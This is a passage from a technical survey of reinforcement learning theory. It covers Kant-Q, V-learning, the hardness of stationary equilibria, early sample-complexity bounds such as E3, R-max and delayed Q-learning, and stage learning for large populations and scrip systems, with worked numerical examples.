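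This restriction makes the environment stationary for learning. When everyone takes action a, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the state and a. The other agents' policies affect how often updates happen, but not their average target. The ordinary convergence theory for a single learner then applies, as long as the agents keep reaching every entry.

With independent exploration, they reach some entries at the rate (ε/m)^N. To remove this factor, the agents agree on a random seed before play. Each uses the seed to start its own copy of the same random number generator, which picks an action uniformly at random in every round. All the agents therefore take the same random action, every round produces an update, and a visit to a state reaches any given entry with probability 1/m. The agents send no messages during play. After a fixed number of rounds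 they stop exploring and follow their tables. (Play must also restart from varied states, because matched actions alone may never lead to some of them.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests one of eight catch sizes, and the remaining fish then double, up to 20 tons per agent. With five agents and ε = 0.5, independent exploration reaches an entry that no agent prefers once in 16⁵ (about 1.05 million) visits to its state, and training lasted a million rounds. With shared exploration, the agents learned to take 10 tons a month each from a full lake, and each caught 120 tons over a year. With independent exploration, the lake lasted 5.4 months on average and each agent caught about 50 tons. Independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. With 200 agents, shared exploration still yielded 120 tons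 per agent.

The agents reach what the economist John Roemer calls a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which they all follow the same fixed policy and none would prefer that they all switch to another. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, because one agent may gain by departing from it alone. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Kant-Q learned to cooperate, whereas independent Q-learners learned to defect.

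A defector can exploit this. With γ = 0.9, the correct Kant-Q entry for cooperating is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and the entry for defecting is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. When a trained agent cooperates with an opponent that always defects, their actions do not match, so the agent's reward of 0 never lowers the entry of 30. If the agent explores and defects, the actions match, but the update again gives 28. The agent therefore keeps cooperating and getting 0, even if it never stops learning. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes defectors, and they suggest adding a test for whether the other agents use the same reasoning.

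Kant-Q would not fit the scrip system even if everyone were willing to use it. Agents in that system should offer when they are poor but not when they are rich, so agents following the same policy often take different actions, and Kant-Q has no entries for rounds in which they do.

### V-learning

A more general way to avoid the growth in joint actions is to stop storing values for actions at all. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, consider games played in episodes of H rounds, all starting from the same state. For each state and each round of the episode, an agent keeps one number, V, which estimates its total reward from there to the end. The update resembles that of Q-learning:

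new V(s) = (1 − α) × old V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) + bonus]

The agent caps V at the largest reward still available. The bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the state, like the bonuses in Jamieson's course.

Since V does not specify which action to take, each state and round also has its own bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among a few actions when the agent sees only the payoff of the one it chose. V-learning uses a kind designed for payoffs that may change arbitrarily between trials. It guarantees that, in a suitably weighted average over the trials, the agent does almost as well as if it had always taken the single action that turned out best. This guarantee therefore holds even while the other agents keep learning, and the agent does not need to see their actions.

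Let H be the number of rounds in an episode, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and ξ the most that any agent could still gain by switching to a policy of its own. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues proved that H⁵SA/ξ² episodes are enough. The best earlier bound for games with many agents was H⁴S²/ξ² times the number of joint actions. For ten agents with two actions each, ten states and episodes of ten rounds, the new expression is 512 times smaller. With twenty agents it is 524,288 times smaller, because the earlier expression grows about a thousandfold and the new one stays the same.

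The agents reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but this result requires all of them to run V-learning. In two-player zero-sum games, they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with the same sample complexity.

The policy that achieves this draws on the whole of training rather than using the last policy in each state, because the bandit guarantee concerns an average over training. To play, an agent picks a past episode at random. In each state it picks one of its visits there before that episode, follows the policy it had at that visit, and uses that visit's episode as the cutoff in the next state. The procedure closely resembles the imaginary card game in Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof. All the agents draw their random picks from a shared seed, so they replay the same visits, and this provides the common signal that a coarse correlated equilibrium allows. Each agent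 has to store its policies from the whole of training, and its next action can depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

### Policies that depend only on the state

An ordinary Q-table gives a stationary policy, which depends on the current state but not on the round number. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard. No known algorithm solves every problem in the class PPAD in polynomial time, and most researchers expect that none exists. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without states is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

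The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed error. It also holds when the players know all the rules, so more exploration would not help. The proof is unconditional if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, the proof relies on a further conjecture about PPAD.

Taking turns matters because a shared signal is useful only when two agents act at the same time. If only one player acts in each state, every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium. This left open whether games with simultaneous moves were easier. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that computing these equilibria remains PPAD-complete when both players affect the rewards and only one controls how the state changes, even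 if each has just two actions.

If PPAD-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, these theorems rule out a polynomial-time method for finding stationary equilibria in every game. They do not show that a particular network is hard, and a large market in which each agent has little influence may be much easier than the games in the proofs.

The difficulty also disappears if policies may depend on the round number. With known rules, one can work backwards from the last round, solving a game without states at each step. For unknown rules, Daskalakis and colleagues gave a learning method that needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of agents and in the other quantities. Its policies depend only on the current state and the round, unlike those from V-learning. The number of samples grows as 1/ξ³, which *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, a 2023 paper on decentralised learning,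 improved to 1/ξ². At ξ = 0.01 the difference is a factor of 100.

All these bounds still contain the number of joint states. V-learning cannot avoid this factor in general, because a lower bound of H³SA/ξ² episodes, cited by Jin and colleagues, applies even to a single agent. With ten scrip agents, 10¹⁰ joint states, two actions and episodes of ten rounds, that expression equals 2 × 10¹³ even for ξ = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. An agent could instead run V-learning on its own holdings, which take only ten values, but the theorem would no longer apply, because the agent's chance of earning money depends on other agents' holdings, which it cannot see. To avoid the factor, later work studied games with more structure, such as those in which each agent's state evolves separately from the others'.

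## The first bounds on learning time, 1998 to 2006

The guarantee for V-learning includes an upper bound on the number of episodes it needs, but early convergence proofs for Q-learning had no such bound. Between 1998 and 2006, researchers proved the first bounds on how long a single agent needs to learn when outcomes depend on chance. They also designed agents that plan a route to unfamiliar state-action pairs instead of relying on random exploration to reach them.

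### Why one visit is not enough

As in the first worked update, each observation depends both on luck and on the agent's estimate for the next state. Averaging more observations reduces the effect of luck. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 is typically off by 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. But averaging doesn't correct errors in the other entries. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that entries can be wrong by up to 10. Even if the agent removed the effect of luck entirely and updated every entry at once, the largest error might shrink only from 10 to 9, then to 8.1. It could take 44 such updates of the whole table to bring the largest error below 0.1.

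Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1998), turned this reasoning into a bound. They analysed a version called phased Q-learning, in which the agent leaves its table alone while it collects a fixed number of observations of every pair, and then updates all the entries together. If luck adds an error of at most τ in each phase, then

largest new error ≤ γ × largest old error + τ

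Over many phases, the errors due to luck can add up to τ/(1 − γ), which is 10τ when γ = 0.9. To keep that total near 0.1, τ has to be about 0.01, which requires about 10,000 observations of each pair per phase. In the running example, where each rare pair comes up once in 200 rounds, 44 phases would take 44 × 10,000 × 200 = 88 million rounds. This is a cautious estimate because it assumes the errors are always in the same direction.

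The number of observations needed per state-action pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so an agent with 1,000 states needs at most about three times as many per pair as an agent with ten. These observations are far too few to estimate the probability of each possible next state. The agent can still choose well because it only needs the average value of the next state, which takes far fewer observations to estimate.

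Kearns and Singh first assumed an ideal data source that supplies one observation of every state-action pair at a time. For an agent that follows a fixed exploratory policy, they multiplied the resulting bound on learning time by a factor that depends on the mixing time divided by μ_min, the lowest frequency with which the policy visits any pair. If the policy never tries some pair, μ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. They suggested leaving out all pairs below a chosen frequency, which makes the bound finite. The agent then learns the best policy that doesn't use those pairs, which may be much worse than the best policy overall.

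### The learning rate and the cover time

Phased Q-learning is easier to analyse than ordinary Q-learning, which changes an entry after every visit. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, showed that the learning time of ordinary Q-learning depends heavily on how fast the learning rate shrinks. They compared a rate of 1/t at a state-action pair's t-th visit with 1/t^ω, where ω lies between 1/2 and 1.

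Their bounds use a covering time L. In the strict version, the agent visits every state-action pair within any L consecutive rounds. A looser version requires only that, from any starting point, the agent does so with probability at least 1/2. In the running example, with equal time in each state, the looser L is about 540 rounds, less than the average cover time of 586.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rounds that is enough to bring every entry within ξ of its correct value is

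(L^(1+3ω) / ((1 − γ)⁴ξ²))^(1/ω) + (L / (1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω))

The left-hand term covers the effect of chance and grows as ω falls towards 1/2. The right-hand term covers the time needed to remove the initial errors and grows without limit as ω approaches 1. For any fixed ω between these values, the time is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). With a rate of 1/t, the bound instead contains L raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so it is exponential.

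Even-Dar and Mansour also proved that this exponential time is not just a weakness of their argument. The simplest possible case has one state, one action and a reward of 0. The correct value is 0, and the initial entry is 1. With γ = 0.9, each update gives

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × 0.9 × old Q = (1 − 0.1α) × old Q

If α = 1/t, the entry falls roughly as t^−(1−γ), or t^−0.1 here. It is still about 0.47 after 1,000 updates and 0.24 after a million. The number of updates needed to reach 0.1 depends on γ as follows.

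| Discount factor | Rate 1/t | Rate 1/t^0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.9 | about 5 billion | about 900 |
| 0.99 | more than 10⁹⁹ | about 1.4 million |

With a rate of 1/t, the entry is a plain average, so early results that relied on an inaccurate entry count as much as later ones. A rate of 1/t^0.7 gives more weight to recent results. A rate fixed at 1 would need only 22 updates when γ = 0.9, but it would be useless in an environment with random outcomes because the entry would reflect only the latest observation.

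Both schedules in the table meet the two conditions on sums in Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem, so the theorem alone gives a designer no reason to choose the schedule that needs 900 updates over the one that needs 5 billion.

The polynomial bound is still very large. The power of L is smallest when ω is about 0.77, where the bound grows roughly as L^4.3. With L = 540, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the bound is more than 10¹⁹ rounds. This is an upper limit, so the agent may learn much faster, but it suggests that rare exploration slows learning considerably. If ε falls from 0.05 to 0.025, L doubles and the bound becomes about 20 times larger. Later bounds grow much more slowly with the cover time.

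### E3

Even-Dar and Mansour took the agent's way of exploring as given. The cover time of an agent that explores at random can be very long. In the six-state chain, such an agent takes about 3.4 million rounds to reach the last state. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that an agent can avoid such delays by choosing where to explore. Their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), was first published in 1998.

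E3 divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action in it a set number of times, which gives the agent a good estimate of the rewards and next states to expect.

When the agent arrives in a known state, it uses these estimates to compute two plans, one for collecting reward and one for exploring. For both, it merges all the unknown states into one state that it can enter but not leave. For the reward plan, the agent assumes that the merged state gives no reward. For the exploration plan, it assumes that only the merged state gives reward, so the best plan is the one most likely to reach an unknown state. The agent follows the reward plan if it is good enough, and otherwise follows the exploration plan.

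One of the two plans is always useful. The agent doesn't know the best policy for the true environment, but if that policy collects nearly all its reward in known states, the agent can find an equally good plan from its estimates. Otherwise the best policy must enter unknown states fairly often, and the agent can find a plan that gets there at least as often. When the earning plan is not good enough, the exploring plan reaches an unknown state with probability at least ξ/(2G), where G is the largest total reward possible over the planning horizon. With G = 10 and ξ = 1, this probability is at least 1 in 20.

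An agent with a fixed ε explores by taking one unusual action and then returning to its usual behaviour, while E3 explores with a whole sequence of actions. Once E3 has learned the first five states of the six-state chain, it reaches the end in five rounds by moving forward every time.

In the discounted case, E3 stops after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ξ, 1/δ and the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then has a policy whose value from its current state is within ξ of the best possible. The guarantee doesn't cover every other state, some of which the agent may never have visited.

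Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to keep their bounds small. With ten states, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and ξ = 1, their formula gives roughly 3 × 10¹³ trials of each action before a state counts as known, ignoring constants and logarithms. They acknowledged that the bounds were far too large to show that the algorithm was practical, but they expected it to do much better on natural problems.

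### R-max and opponents

Making separate plans for earning and exploring is risky when there is an opponent, who could behave one way while the agent explores and another way when it tries to earn. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) proposed an agent that uses a single plan for both. The agent keeps a model of the whole environment and assumes that every combination it has not yet tried often enough gives the largest possible reward, R_max, and then leads to an imaginary state that gives R_max forever. It follows the best plan in this model. Once it has tried a combination often enough, it replaces the optimistic assumption with what it has observed.

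This extends Koenig and Simmons's optimistic starting values to environments with random outcomes. The agent keeps its optimistic assumption about where an action leads until it has a large sample of results, so a few unlucky ones cannot make it abandon the action.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved their result for two-player zero-sum stochastic games, which include ordinary single-agent environments as a special case. In a game, the agent keeps an entry for each state and each pair of actions the two players can take, as minimax-Q does. It chooses the plan that guarantees the most reward against any opponent.

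An opponent can keep a learner away from parts of the game. This was a problem for minimax-Q but is not one for R-max, because an agent kept away from unfamiliar combinations stays among familiar ones, where its model is accurate. The agent then earns about as much as it predicted, and since its predictions were optimistic, this is at least close to the most it could guarantee with full knowledge of the game. If it earns much less, it must be encountering unfamiliar combinations, and there is a limited number of those to learn about. The agent never has to determine whether it is exploring or earning at a given moment.

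The guarantee is for average reward instead of discounted reward. Let T be the number of rounds after which a policy's average reward is reliably close to its long-run level. With high probability, R-max comes within 2ξ of the best average that any policy with this T can guarantee, after a number of rounds polynomial in T, 1/ξ and the numbers of states and actions. But the number of observations that counts as "often enough" is again very large. With ten states, T = 10, R_max = 1 and ξ = 0.1, the agent needs (4 × 10 × 10 × 1/0.1)³, or 64 billion, observations of each combination. Rao and Whiteson, who later proposed a modified algorithm called V-MAX, argued that R-max also performs poorly in practice because it explores at random within each state until it has enough observations.

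Brafman and Tennenholtz note that R-max offers the same protection in games that are not zero-sum. This protection helps a member of the scrip system very little, because the other members could all refuse ever to hire or serve it. The most it can guarantee itself is therefore 0, which it can get by doing nothing. An agent using R-max would also need to observe the joint state and everyone's actions, as a joint-action learner does.

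### Delayed Q-learning

E3 and R-max store an estimated model of where each action leads, which can take up to S²A numbers for S states and A actions, while a Q-table takes only SA. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) showed that a form of Q-learning they called delayed Q-learning could give a similar guarantee without such a model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

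Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every entry starts at 1/(1 − γ), the largest value possible. The agent always takes the action with the largest entry and never explores at random. It also does not change an entry after each visit. It waits until it has m observations of the pair, averages them, and sets

new Q(s, a) = average of the m observations + ξ₁

where ξ₁ is a small bonus that keeps the entry optimistic. It makes the change only if this lowers the entry by at least ξ₁.

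With γ = 0.9 and ξ₁ = 0.1, all entries start at 10. If an action gives no reward and leads to a state that the agent still values at 10, the average of the observations is 9 and the entry drops to 9.1. If nothing else in the table has changed by the time the agent has another m observations of the pair, the average is again 9, so the entry stays at 9.1. The agent then stops collecting data for this pair until some other entry changes, since further observations would probably give the same result.

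Each successful update lowers an entry by at least 0.1, and no entry can fall below 0, so an entry can change at most 100 times and the scrip agent's 20 entries at most 2,000 times. The formula for m, the number of observations each update requires, gives about 73,000 for 20 entries and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The updates alone could therefore use up to 147 million observations, and even then the guarantee would allow the agent to fall short of the optimal value by more than 3 out of a possible 10.

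Strehl and colleagues measured success by a standard that Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced. It counts the rounds in which the agent's current way of behaving is worse than optimal by more than ξ, looking ahead from the state it is in. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, delayed Q-learning has at most

SA / ((1 − γ)⁸ξ⁴)

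such rounds. They need not all come at the start. Nor does every entry have to be accurate in the end. If an action's entry is too high but still below that of a better action, the agent can leave it alone for good.

The new bound grows as SA, the number of states times the number of actions, whereas the best earlier bound grew as S²A. For 1,000 states and two actions, SA is 2,000 and S²A is 2 million. An agent can therefore learn to act well from fewer observations than it would need to describe its environment in full. Kakade had already proved that no algorithm's learning time can grow more slowly than SA, apart from logarithmic factors. The other factors in the new bound are still large, and for the scrip agent with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the full expression comes to 2 billion rounds.

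Delayed Q-learning would also have trouble in a network whose other members change their behaviour, because its entries can only go down. Suppose offering at 3 units has been a poor choice because nineteen others were always offering, so its entry has dropped. If fifteen of them leave, offering becomes more valuable, but new experience cannot raise the entry. E3 and R-max have a similar weakness, since both treat what they have learned about a known state or combination as settled.

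### When exploration changes the best action

If an agent keeps exploring at random, there is also a question of which policy it should learn. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a small deterministic example with three states, two actions (left and right) and γ = 0.9. Going right from the middle state is slightly better, but it leads to a state where one action carries a large penalty. An agent that never explores avoids that action, while one that keeps exploring will sometimes take it by accident.

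| Value of the choice in the middle state | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| Exploratory actions half of the time | 58.8 | 58.6 |

The best choice therefore changes from right to left once the agent takes its own exploration into account. As with the walker at the edge of the cliff, Q-learning and SARSA lead to different choices. Q-learning learns the values in the upper row however much the agent explores, so it rates going right higher, while SARSA rates going left higher.

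The choice hardly matters in this example. An agent that explores half of the time loses only 0.2 by going right, but it loses 17 by exploring at that rate instead of not at all. Singh and colleagues point out that the difference between the two choices can be greater in other environments. The difference should usually be smaller when exploration is rare, because accidents happen less often.

They also proved that SARSA converges when exploration never stops. Their theorem covers agents that rank the actions in each state by their current entries and choose each rank with a fixed probability, such as 0.95 for the better of two actions and 0.05 for the other. SARSA then learns the best policy available to an agent that must explore this way.

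### Exploration that fades away

The two kinds of learner agree again if exploration gradually disappears. Singh and colleagues called an agent's behaviour "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always takes the action with the largest Q-table entry. Under GLIE, both Q-learning and SARSA converge to the correct Q-table if every state can be reached from every other and the learning rates satisfy the usual conditions. The agent's behaviour also becomes optimal, which the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan had not covered.

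Singh and colleagues proved that the schedule in the Technion notes, with an exploration probability of c/n at the n-th visit to a state, meets both conditions. But in the six-state chain it makes visits to the later states extremely rare. Suppose c = 0.5 and the agent counts its visits to each state separately. After n visits to the first state, the agent has moved on to the second an average of 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) times. That average reaches five when n is about 12,400. An average of five visits to the third state therefore takes about 12,400 visits to the second, and reaching the second that often takes a number of visits to the first that has more than 10,000 digits. The agent may get further by luck early on, when it still explores often, but it will hardly ever return.

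Kearns and Singh suggested a version in which the agent explores by following whole plans, which it starts less often over time, instead of by taking single exploratory actions. The agent would then not need several rare events in a row to reach the end of the chain. But if it starts such a plan with probability 1/t in round t, it starts only about 14 of them in its first million rounds.

Fading exploration also makes the agent slower to adapt, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. With c = 0.5, after 10,000 visits to a state the agent tries its unusual action there about once in 20,000 visits, so it could easily miss a change in the other agents' behaviour. Constant exploration keeps producing new evidence, but their convergence theorem for it requires the learning rate to shrink to zero. They call this combination somewhat self-contradictory, because the agent keeps exploring after it can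 no longer learn from what it finds. An agent in a changing network would have to keep both its exploration and its learning rate above zero.

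## Stage learning in large populations and the problem of state, 2009 to 2011

An agent that keeps learning while the others change their behaviour mixes observations from several environments. In 2009, Kash and colleagues studied agents that keep their usual behaviour fixed for a block of rounds, called a stage, and revise it only at the end. They proved that this works for large populations in games without state, but had no proof for games with state. They explained why running Q-learning inside each stage would be too slow, and in a simulated scrip system they used a method designed for that game instead.

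### Large anonymous games

In a large anonymous game, infinitely many agents choose from the same finite list of actions in every round. An agent's payoff can depend on chance, but the odds depend only on its own action and on the share of the population that chooses each action. On a shared network link, for example, delays depend on how much traffic there is and not on who sends it. (The infinite population simplifies the proof. With a large finite one, a few small error terms appear.)

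Payoffs must also change gradually as the shares change. The distance between two sets of shares is the sum of the differences for each action. If 5 per cent of agents switch from one action to another, one share falls by 0.05 and another rises by 0.05, so the distance is 0.1. The condition, called Lipschitz continuity, requires a constant C such that for every action a and any two sets of shares ρ and ρ′

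|u(a, ρ) − u(a, ρ′)| ≤ C × distance between ρ and ρ′

where u(a, ρ) is the expected payoff of action a when the shares are ρ. With C = 1, a switch by 5 per cent of agents changes no expected payoff by more than 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that agents who never made mistakes would eventually stop changing their actions. Everyone starts with a random action, then everyone repeatedly switches at once to a best reply to the current shares of agents playing each action. Game theorists call this best-reply dynamics. The process must stop after finitely many steps, even if agents sometimes choose replies slightly worse than the best. The population is then in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, because a population that all plays rock would switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and so on forever.

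Kash and colleagues argue that games designed by people often have this property and that the process is usually short. If the starting shares have a single best reply, and so does every case in which all agents take the same action, the process takes at most as many steps as there are actions.

### How a stage works

The algorithm comes from a 1998 report by Friedman and Shenker. An agent needs to know only its own actions and payoffs. It starts with a usual action picked at random. In each stage of 1/ε² rounds, it takes its usual action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. When the stage ends, it averages each action's payoffs from that stage, makes the action with the highest average its new usual action, and discards the data.

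With ε = 0.05, a stage lasts 1/ε² = 400 rounds and the agent explores about 20 times. Halving ε makes the stage four times as long and doubles the number of exploratory moves to about 40. The exponent 2 is arbitrary, but the number of exploratory moves per stage has to grow as ε falls. A stage of 1/ε rounds would be too short, because it would contain one exploratory move on average however small ε was.

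### Why most agents find a good reply

During a stage, no agent changes its usual action, so in an infinite population the share of agents taking each action stays the same from round to round. Each agent therefore faces a stationary environment, and the chance that it seriously misjudges an action falls exponentially with the number of times it tries that action.

A small share e of agents will still choose badly. In the next stage, the population departs from exact best-reply dynamics because these agents have the wrong usual action and everyone explores with probability ε. Together these differences move the action shares by a distance of at most 2(e + ε) and so change expected payoffs by at most 2C(e + ε).

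Let ξ be the largest acceptable shortfall from the best payoff. If e + ε is below ξ/(8C), each action's expected payoff differs by at most ξ/4 between the actual population and the perfect one. The gap between two actions' payoffs then differs by at most ξ/2, so an action within ξ/2 of the best in the actual population is within ξ of the best in the perfect one. The agents who learn well in one stage therefore take the next step of approximate best-reply dynamics, and errors don't build up from stage to stage.

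Suppose there are two actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, C = 1 and ξ = 0.4. Then e + ε must be below 0.05. With ε = 0.04, an agent tries its unusual action about 25 times per stage. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on errors in averages, up to 14 per cent of agents could misjudge that action by 0.2 in the harmful direction, which is too many. With ε = 0.02, there are about 50 trials and the bound falls to about 2 per cent. This keeps e + ε to at most about 0.04, but each stage lasts 2,500 rounds instead of 625.

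The population needs as many stages as approximate best-reply dynamics take steps, and that number doesn't grow with the number of agents. In the 2011 journal version, Kash and colleagues also proved that learning still works when a small share of agents behave arbitrarily or even try to disrupt it. That share has to be below ξ/(6C), which is just under 7 per cent in this example, and ε has to be small enough.

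### The contribution game

The main experiments used a game in which agents choose how much effort to contribute to a joint project, from 0 to 19. In the 2009 version, an agent that contributes x when the others contribute y receives 2xy minus a cost. The cost is (x − 1)² for contributions from 2 to 8 and rises sharply for contributions above 8. Everyone contributing 8 is an equilibrium, because when the others contribute 8, an agent receives 128 − 49 = 79 for contributing 8, 76 for contributing 7, and at most 63 for contributing 9.

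Kash and colleagues compared setting y to the average contribution of all the other agents with setting it to the contribution of one partner picked at random. The 2011 experiments used a different payoff formula, 4xy − (x − 5)³, which also has an equilibrium at 8.

| Version | ε | Rounds per stage | Average trials of each unusual action per stage | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, average of others | 0.05 | 250 | 0.7 | roughly 2,500 |
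| 2009, random partner | 0.01 | 2,000 | 1.1 | about 20,000 |
| 2011, average of others | 0.05 | 250 | 0.7 | roughly 1,000 |
| 2011, random partner | 0.05 | 2,500 | 6.6 | about 10,000 |

(The times for average payoffs assume as many stages as with random partners, since both papers describe the numbers as similar.)

Kash and colleagues chose stage lengths that worked well in practice, and none of them is exactly 1/ε² rounds. With average payoffs, an agent has only about a 48 per cent chance of trying any particular unusual action during a stage. That is enough because other agents' exploration hardly affects the average in a large population, so an agent can learn what an action is worth from a single trial. Among 100 agents, one that contributes 19 instead of 8 raises the average for the others by only 0.11.

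With random partners, one trial can be badly misleading. An agent that tries 7 and meets a partner contributing 18 gets 216 instead of the usual 76. In the 2009 settings, an agent explores about 20 times per stage, and each partner is exploring with probability 0.01, so in about 18 per cent of stages the agent meets another exploring agent at least once while exploring. The agents did learn, but they still made mistakes often, even in large populations.

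The number of agents also affected learning. Two agents behaved chaotically, because each one's mistakes changed the other's best reply. Ten agents learned but often made mistakes. With 100 agents and average payoffs, mistakes were rare, and results were similar for up to 5,000 agents.

Kash and colleagues conclude that designers could speed up learning by publishing statistics about what agents do. An agent that knew the distribution of contributions could tell whether a high payoff was typical or due to an unusual partner.

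### Few agents and sudden changes in payoffs

To show that the theorem's conditions are needed, Kash and colleagues built a game in which three agents each choose an action from 0 to k. When all three take the same action below k, each agent's best reply is the next action up. All three playing k is an equilibrium. When two agents take different actions, the third agent's best reply is usually 0. Suppose all three are at 3, and one moves to 5 by mistake while the others move to 4. Their best replies then take them to (5, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and they have to work their way up again from 1.

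| Top action k | Stages with perfect best replies (typical) | Stages that learners needed (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 19 | 21 | 39.5 |
| 29 | 31 | 102.7 |
| 39 | 41 | 246.6 |

For k = 39, each stage lasted 4,000 rounds, so the learners took nearly a million rounds to reach the top. Kash and colleagues conjecture that the time grows exponentially with k. A large population has the same problem if it isn't anonymous and everyone's payoff depends on the actions of three particular members.

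In another example, adding agents makes learning harder. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 if the other agents all take the same action, whether 0 or 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. If agents start with random choices and then make perfect best replies, they all switch to action 0 and then all switch to action 1. But a single exploring agent can change the reward for action 1 from 10 to 0, so the game violates the continuity condition.

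With ε = 0.05, agents in this simulation departed from their usual action in about 2.5 per cent of rounds, probably because an exploring agent chose between both actions at random. With ten agents, the other nine all play action 0 in about 80 per cent of rounds, so action 1 yields 8 on average, and the agents settled on it. With 100 agents, the other 99 all play action 0 in about 8 per cent of rounds, so action 1 yields 0.8 on average. A few lucky agents switched to it, did badly, and switched back. Groups of 1,000 agents stayed at action 0.

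Exploration also visibly affected play in a simulation of 90 agents sharing network links, where payoffs changed abruptly once demand exceeded capacity. In equilibrium, the least restricted third of the agents should send data at rate 9. But exploration by the other agents left a little spare capacity, which made rate 10 better for a few agents in that third. Once too many had switched to 10, rate 9 was better again, so a small group kept alternating between the two, though play remained close to the equilibrium.

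### Q-learning inside a stage

In a scrip system, whether an agent should offer its services depends on how much money it has, so the system isn't a large anonymous game in the theorem's sense. Kash and colleagues outline how stage learning could be extended to such games. In each stage, an agent would follow a fixed policy instead of a fixed action, and explore other actions with probability ε. It would use an off-policy method such as Q-learning to work out the best policy from its observations, then follow that policy in the next stage.

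Simple averages of rewards would not be enough for an agent to discover a policy that differs from its current one in several states. When the agent departs from its policy once, it returns to the old policy in the next round, so its later rewards measure only what the unusual action is worth when the old policy follows it. With Q-learning, the agent could discover such a policy because the method is off-policy.

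According to Kash and colleagues, however, Q-learning in practice usually needs hundreds of observations of every state-action pair, and observing each pair even once takes about |S||A|/ε rounds. They did not run Q-learning to test this, and they give no source for "hundreds". The proven bounds are higher, requiring thousands of observations or more.

At ε = 0.05, |S||A|/ε is 400 rounds for the scrip agent, the length of one stage. A stage contains about 20 exploratory moves, or two for each of the ten rare pairs if the agent spends equal time at each level of wealth. The agent has about a 13 per cent chance of missing any particular rare pair during a stage. Observing each rare pair 100 times takes about 20,000 rounds, or 50 stages.

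The agent could combine its data from 50 stages, but the other agents would have revised their policies 49 times in the meantime, which is the problem that stages are meant to solve. The theorem's remedy is a smaller ε, which makes stages longer. To get 1,000 exploratory moves into one stage of 1/ε² rounds, ε has to be 0.001, and the stage lasts a million rounds. All these figures are for an agent that spends equal time at every level. If it spends only 1 per cent of its time at 9 units, a 400-round stage gives it an average of 0.2 trials of the unusual action there.

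### Other agents' states

Longer stages would not remove the dependence on other agents' states, because agents keep earning and spending money even while all policies are fixed. Suppose all agents have been offering to work whenever they hold fewer than 7 units, and at the start of a stage they lower this threshold to 5. Those with 5 or 6 units immediately stop offering, so work is easier to get until they have spent some of their money. Observations from the start of the stage are therefore a poor guide to the rest of it.

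Kash and colleagues write that some property of the game would have to guarantee that the distribution of states is "in some sense 'well behaved'", but they don't define the phrase. Extending their proof would at least require the distribution to settle soon after agents fix their policies and to change only slightly when a few agents choose differently. In the 2011 version, they cite Adlakha and Johari's work on mean-field equilibrium as providing one such condition. In a mean-field equilibrium, each agent responds to a stable distribution of the others' states. They also suggest that public statistics might help.

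*An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) uses the same terms to describe a scrip system in which every agent keeps a fixed threshold. The share of agents holding each amount of money then settles near a predictable pattern. In one simulation of 1,000 agents, this took only about three rounds per agent.

### Two probabilities instead of a table

Kash and colleagues did not use a Q-table for the scrip system. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) had pointed out that an agent needs to know only how often it will make a request and how often customers will choose it to work, both of which it can estimate from its own experience. If these probabilities stay constant, the agent faces a Markov decision process with known rewards and can calculate the best policy directly.

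That policy is a threshold k, meaning that the agent offers to work whenever it holds fewer than k units. Kash and colleagues give a formula for it. The best threshold is the largest k for which

cost of working ≤ benefit of service × average of γ^J

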